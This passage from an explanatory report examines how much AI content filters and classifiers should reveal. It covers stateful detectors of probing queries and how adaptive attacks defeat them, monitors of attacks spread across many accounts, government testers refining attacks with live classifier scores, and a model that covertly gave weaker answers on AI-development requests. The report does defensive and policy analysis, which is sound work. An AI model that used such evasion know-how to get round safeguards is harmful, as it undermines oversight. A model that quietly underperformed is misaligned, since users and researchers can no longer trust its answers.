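| NES with verdicts | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
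| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HSJA | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The older detector flags so few queries because it clears the history after each alarm and then needs another 50 queries before it can raise another. Blacklight can flag the second query of an attack. In tests on four image collections, it detected every attack, usually within 2 to 7 queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false-positive rate was below 0.1%.

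These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found that adapting attacks to such detectors raised their success rate from close to 0% to almost 100% against four detectors, including these two.

### Harmless queries that resemble each other

Blacklight's low false-positive rate was measured on collections of unrelated photographs, but real customers may send images that look alike, such as stills from a security camera. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) added enough camera stills to the harmless images to make up 29% of the total. Blacklight's average false-positive rate rose to 31% for small images and 42% for large ones, mostly because of the stills. Adjusting Blacklight's settings eliminated the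 false alarms, but it then caught only 67% of the probing queries for small images and 54% for large ones.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain why such a trade-off is hard to avoid. In their simplest model, the detector flags an image only if its fingerprint is identical to an earlier one, and

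detection rate ≤ 1 − *m*(1 − *f*),

where *m* is the chance that an adversary's small change produces a new fingerprint and *f* is the false-positive rate. If *m* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.1%, the detector can catch at most about half of the probing queries. The provider can lower *m* by making the fingerprints coarser, but then more unrelated images have the same fingerprint and *f* rises. In tests on up to a million images, catching more probing queries always meant more false alarms.

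Lee and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by adding a second check. When their detector finds at least 15 similar queries, it tests whether the classifier's scores for them follow a pattern over time. Scores for camera stills vary roughly at random, while an adversary's scores tend to move in one direction because each query builds on the last. With this check, the detector caught nearly all the probing queries, with average false-positive rates of 0% for small images and 6% for large ones.

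The second check might not help the novelist, however, because a writer who softens a blocked scene draft by draft also sends similar messages with steadily falling scores. The check can distinguish an adversary from a camera, but probably not from an honest person trying to comply with the filter.

### Queries spread over many accounts

A detector that looks at one account at a time fails when the adversary has enough accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites an Anthropic report of attempts to copy its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At that scale, 800,000 queries come to only about 33 per account. No single query or account needs to look unusual, and the AI Security Institute recommends monitoring across requests for this kind of reason.

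Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor that combines weak evidence from several accounts. The monitor scores how suspicious each request looks, then groups it with earlier requests of similar meaning. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model checks the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they belong to one attack.

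In simulated traffic, this monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than one that judged each conversation alone, and it added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The simulation contained at most 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a large service probably has many more. The attacks were cyberattacks split across accounts, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would detect someone probing a filter.

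Khilar studied model extraction, which is closer to that problem. The experiments used real chatbot conversations, with 50 simulated accounts working together to copy the model, each sending about as many queries as an ordinary user. When the accounts asked questions from a ready-made collection, monitors that looked at groups of accounts caught them in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that looked at single accounts caught practically none.

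An alarm didn't reveal the whole group. In earlier tests of one of these monitors, nearly all the accounts it flagged belonged to the group, but they made up only 12 to 31% of its 50 accounts. Suspending them would have left most of the accounts open.

The adversary's accounts also made up 14 to 50% of all monitored accounts. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that caught the copying reliably without too many false alarms. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. A provider can do much better if it has already identified some of the accounts, for instance from payment details. Starting from 30% of the adversary's accounts, one method found nearly all the rest, although it used thresholds that a provider couldn't have set in advance.

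### Operators who test their filters

Operators can look like adversaries when they test a filter. An operator who masks the words of a blocked message one at a time sends a series of nearly identical queries, and one who compares two configurations sends every stored message twice. OWASP warns that systematic testing and research can resemble an attack.

Khilar measured how often this happens with a related kind of testing. When groups of 3 or 10 harmless accounts ran a standard set of maths questions to measure a model's ability, the monitor raised an alarm in 79 to 80% of weeks, about as often as it did for real copying.

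A better monitor can't solve this problem if honest testers and adversaries send the same kinds of queries. Suppose honest testers behave exactly like the adversary in a share *π* of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share *α* of weeks. Khilar shows that no monitor that uses only queries can catch the adversary in more than *α*/*π* of weeks. If *α* is 1% and *π* is 10%, the monitor can catch the adversary in at most 10% of weeks.

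The provider therefore needs information from outside the queries. An operator could register its test accounts in advance, and the provider could ask for an explanation before suspending anyone. Exemptions from bans, like those the AI Security Institute had, are also useful to an adversary, so the provider has to check who receives them.

### Anthropic's charge for refused requests

Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has written anything. As of September 2026, these are requests refused for biological harm, for help with building competing AI models, or for trying to make the model write out its internal reasoning. Refusals for cyber harm, for other violations of the usage policy, or without a named category are free if they come before any output. All refusals count towards the customer's rate limit.

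The stated aim is to disrupt attempts to bypass Anthropic's safeguards "at scale". The company chose these three categories because it measures few false positives in them, and it may change the list as it takes new measurements. Early refusals by the cyber classifier are therefore free for both an adversary probing it and a security researcher refused by mistake.

Suppose an adversary sends 100,000 requests of 400 input tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), and the classifier refuses them all before any output. At $4 per million input tokens, the cost is

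100,000 × 400 × $4 / 1,000,000 = $160.

Each refusal costs $0.0016, so 800,000 refused requests would cost $1,280. This might discourage someone who probes out of curiosity, but not a company that wants to copy a filter or a criminal group that expects to earn more than that. The charge is a weak deterrent on its own and works better alongside measures that force the adversary to send more queries or keep replacing accounts.

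Honest customers pay the same rate when a classifier in one of the three categories refuses them by mistake. For a short question, losing the answer matters far more than the $0.0016 charge. But the charge grows with the length of the request, so a biologist who submits 100,000 tokens of research papers would pay $0.40 for each wrongful refusal. An operator that retries refused requests on another model pays for both attempts.

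Anthropic doesn't say how low the volume of false positives is. A small number across all customers could still fall mostly on a few of them, such as biology laboratories. An operator can also run up a large bill by mistake. If a program's standing instructions tell the model to write out its reasoning, the classifier may refuse every request the program sends. After 100,000 refused requests of 400 tokens each, that operator would owe the same $160 as the adversary.

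## Who should see which details

A provider that can't tell an honest operator's queries from an adversary's can still give different groups different amounts of detail. It can keep the full record for its own staff, send operators the scores they need to set thresholds, and leave operators to give end users a short reason. The table shows what five groups need and what could happen if their information leaked.

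| Group | What they need | What a leak could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff | Everything, including the model itself | Outsiders can test messages in private, as Skylight Cyber tested files on Cylance's model |
| Operators | Category, score, threshold and matched text for their own traffic | Outsiders can measure the effect of each edit and may read end users' messages |
| Trusted testers | Live scores, design documents, accounts exempt from bans | Outsiders get working attacks and a guide to finding more |
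| End users | Notice that the filter acted, the rule it applied, a way to object | Little, since an adversary can get the same notice by sending a message |
| Outside researchers | Many past decisions, with categories and text | End users lose privacy, and scores could help someone train a copy |

Revealing scores as people submit messages does more harm than leaking old ones. If someone publishes last year's log, an adversary can see how the filter scored other people's messages, but not how it will score the next version of the adversary's own message. If the writing website attaches a score to every refusal, the adversary can measure the effect of each edit as they make it.

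One careless operator can also expose the others. Websites that use the same classifier get the same scores, so an adversary can perfect a message on a website that leaks them and then send it to the rest. Suppose 200 operators share a classifier and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking its scores. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Researchers seldom need live access to a filter. To test whether it flags one dialect more than another, they need thousands of past decisions, and named levels such as "low" or "high" would often be enough. Publishing exact scores is riskier, because a set of 50,000 scored messages would contain as many examples as Orekondy and colleagues used to copy each of their image classifiers.

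Separate reports protect very little if anyone can join the better-informed group, and an adversary can open a developer account with most of the services compared earlier. Some companies already check identities for other purposes. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a programme that lets people verify their identity to keep using a coding model for security work that its classifiers might otherwise interrupt. A provider could require a similar check before returning precise scores, and give everyone else only levels.

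### How details get from operators to outsiders

The simplest leak is a forwarded error message. The website's server sends the novelist's request to the provider and gets back an error that contains the filter's full record. If the programmer has set the server to pass errors on unchanged, the record appears in the novelist's browser.

Operators also paste logs into bug reports and public forums. The developer in *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG* posted the whole Azure error record and got advice from another user. The post revealed little, because the record contained only levels and yes-or-no results. A similar post would reveal much more if the filter returned thirteen unrounded scores.

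A third route is code that runs on the end user's device. A web page may receive the full report and display only the word "blocked", but anyone can read the rest with the browser's built-in tools. In February 2026, a user of OpenAI's coding tool Codex noticed that it had become slower and felt different. They turned on its detailed log and found that GPT-5.2 had written the answer, although they had been using GPT-5.3-Codex. They described this in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* and suspected OpenAI's new cybersecurity checks. The log included the model's name but no reason for the switch.

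OpenAI had documented these checks, which reroute risky-looking traffic to the less capable model. But when it published the documentation, only a test version of one Codex program displayed a notice of the switch, and the other programs were due to get it within days. Until then, users of those programs could learn about the switch from the documentation, but those who didn't read it saw only a change in quality.

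An operator can close all three routes by having its server write a separate message for the end user. The message might contain the category and a reference number, while the full record stays in the operator's log. If the novelist complains and quotes the number, the website's staff can look up the score. Mail headers are harder to control because they travel with the email, as Proofpoint's did.

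### Live scores for government testers

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described how government teams from the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers had direct access to classifier scores, and that this let them refine their attack strategies and do more targeted exploratory research.

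Besides the scores, Anthropic gave the testers pre-release prototypes of its safeguards, design details, records of known weaknesses, and its detailed content policies. It also supplied versions of its models with no protection, some protection and full protection, so the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model before trying it against the classifiers. The testers found several kinds of weakness, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw.

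Anthropic doesn't say how many queries the scores saved, and the testers had so many other advantages that its account can't show how much the scores helped. The account is still consistent with the earlier search experiments.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the UK institute's tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025 and covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI let the testers read the reasoning that its safety monitors produced before reaching a decision. It also gave them its internal policy, models without some of the usual restrictions, and a way to switch off individual protections to test the others separately. OpenAI disabled its account-banning system during the tests.

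According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product or in how OpenAI enforced its policy, and others led to further training of the classifiers. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and safeguard details from both companies.

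OpenAI acknowledges that this access made testing more efficient and that real attackers wouldn't have it. Without it, some of the failures would have been much harder to find. Towards the end of testing, finding an attack that worked across many requests took sophisticated techniques and set off a lot of moderation flags. OpenAI expects that so many flags would eventually get a malicious user banned.

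Both accounts come from the companies and a partner agency, and neither includes a comparison group. Still, they are evidence that internal scores and reasoning can help an adversary, because the testers did what an adversary would do and both companies say the access made it easier. The companies can accept that risk because they know who the testers are and can fix what they find. Until they fix a flaw, a leaked description of a working attack would be more dangerous than a leaked score.

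### Wikipedia's hidden filters and Reddit's AutoModerator

Since 2009, English Wikipedia has used edit filters, which are hand-written rules that check an edit before the site saves it. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) gives the example of an editor who adds a string of random capitals and digits to the article on sea otters. The edit triggers filter 50, named "Shouting". Wikipedia warns the editor that the edit is probably unconstructive and points to places to get help. The editor can report a false positive or revise the text and submit it again.

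Wikipedia publishes the rule for its filter 50. With a few exceptions, the filter flags new editors who add more than 12 characters to an article, with at least five capital letters in a row. Anyone who reads the rule can avoid it by using fewer capitals, but using fewer capitals is what the filter is meant to encourage. Wikipedia loses very little by publishing a rule when the easiest way to evade it is to stop the unwanted behavior.

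Under Wikipedia's guidelines, filter managers should hide a rule only where necessary, for example in cases of long-term abuse, where the person targeted could read a public rule and work around it. The guidelines also recommend a short description that names the general behaviour but not the account responsible, although some filters do include account names.

Operators can keep a filter's rule private and still show other details about it. On Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers plan their work, one developer proposed letting ordinary users see a private filter's number, description and last change, whether it was switched on, and what kind of action it took. The developer put off deciding whether to show the number of matches. That number could help an adversary if a filter only records matching edits and displays no warning, because a rise just after an edit suggests that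 the edit matched.

The group that can read private rules is fairly large. English Wikipedia had 1,181 administrators in March 2019, and 154 people with permission to write filters that May. Wikipedia's edit filter helper policy describes another role, which lets trusted editors who aren't administrators read the code and logs of private filters but not change them. There were 23 of these helpers according to a 2024 copy of the policy. With so many readers, a rule could easily leak, but someone is also more likely to notice a bad one.

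Reddit's AutoModerator checks posts and comments against rules written by each community's volunteer moderators. Only those moderators can see the settings page that holds the rules, unless they choose to make it public. A rule can remove a post silently or leave a comment that explains what to fix. A community might therefore tell authors that their title lacks a required tag while keeping its list of spam phrases private.

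Both systems have lasted for years, which shows that large communities can work with partial secrecy. They are weaker evidence that secrecy stops evasion. Vaseva and Müller-Birn's study is exploratory and describes how the Wikipedia community runs its filters. It does not compare how often people evade public and private ones.

### What explanations do for end users

The best-known study of explanations to end users also comes from Reddit. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million posts to examine what people did after moderators removed something they had written. It sorted the explanations by topic and found that they often taught users the community's norms. In its regression models, users who received an explanation had lower odds of another removal. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage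 over those from bots, so a filter might provide the same benefit at low cost.

The study can't prove that the explanations caused the improvement, because moderators chose which removals to explain. They may have given explanations more often to well-meaning newcomers, who would have learned the rules anyway, than to obvious troublemakers. Communities that explain their decisions may also be better run in other ways. A regression can adjust for differences the researchers measured, but not for a moderator's impression of someone's motives.

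A content filter removes fewer posts when people learn to follow a rule, but also when they learn to break it without getting caught. Someone would have to read the later posts to tell the two apart.

UF Warrington College of Business describes a smaller study that comes closer to doing this. Liangfei Qiu and a coauthor followed about 10,000 Reddit users through more than 99,000 posts in 40 communities. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and wrote better posts, and both effects were stronger when they had received an explanation. The team measured quality partly by upvotes from other users, and a spammer who has only learned to avoid a filter is unlikely to get many. But the result is still an association, and upvotes also depend on the topic and the time of day.

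Explanations of removals may also affect users who only read them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) examined 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users in two large communities, r/askreddit and r/science, over 13 months. Users who had seen explanations of other people's removals went on to post and interact more than matched users who hadn't. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but those who saw explanations may already have been more involved in the community. The increase in posting is also not evidence that the posts were better. The paper cites earlier research by Jhaver and others in which notices and reasons were among the key factors in whether users considered a removal fair.

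*Who, Why, and How*, a more recent study, suggests that averages like these hide large differences. It covers 11,795,036 moderation events involving 9,285,410 Reddit users between 2021 and 2025, and relates users' later behaviour to who moderated the post, what rule it broke and how the message was worded. That is an average of only 1.27 events per user, so at least 73% of the users appear just once. Some of them learned the rules and others must have left, but we can't tell which from a count of removals.

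All these studies concern posts that other people can see. A novelist using a chatbot alone has no community whose norms she can learn, and she can retry within seconds. The Reddit results therefore give some reason to expect that explanations help honest users comply, but they don't measure how much the same explanations help someone probing a filter.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives people a right to reasons when a service restricts their content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Restrictions include removing a post, making it harder to find, stopping payments and closing an account. The service must send a statement that contains at least:

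- what it did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries
- the facts it relied on, including whether someone had reported the content
- whether automated tools found the content or were used in the decision, where this applies
- the law or contract term at issue, and why the content breaks it
- how the person can contest the decision

The statement required by Article 17 must be as precise as reasonably possible and must let the person effectively use their right to object. Nothing in the list requires a score, a threshold or the word that triggered the filter, so a service can comply without giving an adversary the number that would help most.

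The law also doesn't require a service to give a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content sent in high volume, so a spammer can't demand to know why the filter stopped a campaign. The service doesn't have to give one either if it has no electronic contact details for the person.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 17 binds every hosting service, including cloud storage, web hosting and social media. Online platforms must also send their statements to a public, machine-readable database. This gives researchers a large record of decisions, but it contains no scores. All but the smallest platforms must run a complaints system in which qualified staff supervise the outcome.

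Under Article 40, approved researchers can obtain more data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A company can ask the regulator to change a request if sharing the data would create serious weaknesses in its security, as sharing a filter's scores might.

If the writing website takes down a chapter the novelist published, it owes her a statement. The duty falls on the website, not on the company that supplies its filter. But the website can explain its decision properly only if it knows what the filter found.

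The law applies less clearly to a refused chatbot prompt, because the filter acts before anyone has published anything. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, with extra duties from January 2027. Article 17 covers hosting services, so the designation alone doesn't settle whether OpenAI must give reasons for refusing a prompt. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions raised by the designation to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

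### Filters that act without telling the user

Some filters change the answer without blocking the message or giving an explanation. In September 2025, The Decoder reported that ChatGPT was sending emotional prompts to a stricter model without notifying users. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Paying subscribers objected that they had chosen a different model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that they couldn't turn off the switching or easily tell when it happened.

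Anthropic went further in June 2026 with its new model Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model deliberately gave weaker answers when it detected requests about building advanced AI models. In other sensitive areas, such as biology, it openly handed the request to another model. Anthropic had disclosed the hidden limits in a 319-page document published with the model, and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But an individual user would get no sign that an answer had been weakened.

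Researchers and former Anthropic employees protested, and within two days of the release the company promised to make the limits visible. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* summarises the main complaints. Academics said they could no longer trust a benchmark result, because a low score might reflect the hidden limits. Others asked how they could rely on any answer if the limits might have made it worse.

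Anthropic made an unusually direct case for secrecy in an explanation quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic now calls this "the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

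The argument is plausible, since adversaries who can see where a filter stops will look for requests just outside the limit, and the provider will have to block more requests to keep them out. But the claim of very few false positives was hard for anyone else to check, because people who don't know that a filter has acted can't report a mistake. At a rate of 0.03%, the hidden limits would have weakened 3,000 of every 10 million answers, including any weakened by mistake.

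Visible limits do bring complaints. The day after the release, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and received a notice that a less capable model would answer. By the time the article appeared, the question got a normal response. The limits on AI development seem to have stayed fairly precise after they became visible. In September, Anthropic listed them among the categories with the fewest false positives, though the company hasn't published figures from before the change.

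According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, users now see a notice when the model switches and a label naming the model that answered. They can report a mistake with a button, and they can turn off automatic switching. Anthropic also warns them that a file or search result can trigger a block, so rewording the question may not help.

### What a person needs in order to object

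People can't contest a decision they don't know about, so the strongest case for disclosure is for telling them that a filter acted and which rule it applied.

The argument for withholding detail is that the provider cannot tell who is asking. Any right to an explanation would therefore also extend to an adversary with a thousand accounts.

These arguments mostly concern different details. To object, the novelist needs to know that the filter blocked her scene for violence and where to complain. She doesn't need the score of 0.62, which is far more useful to someone comparing two versions of a threat. It is harder to decide whether to show the phrase that caused the match, such as "shoots the guard a warning look", because it may be the only detail that would show her the mistake, but it is also what an adversary would change first.

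A human reviewer can use that detail on the novelist's behalf. The website's moderator opens the full record, sees that a figure of speech triggered the filter, and approves the scene without revealing the score. Review also slows down an adversary trying to learn from the replies. The search described earlier needed thirteen scored answers, which a filter could return in seconds. At one appeal a day, the same search would take almost two weeks, even if the moderator disclosed the score each time.

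Reviewing appeals may be manageable for a website of this size. At a threshold of 0.7, its filter blocked 184 of 10,000 requests. If users appealed every block and a moderator spent 18 seconds on each case, about the average at Snapchat, the reviews would take 55 minutes. Difficult appeals would take longer, and an adversary could flood the queue with hopeless ones. The website would then have to limit appeals per user, and a novelist with many wrongly blocked scenes would also have to wait for answers.
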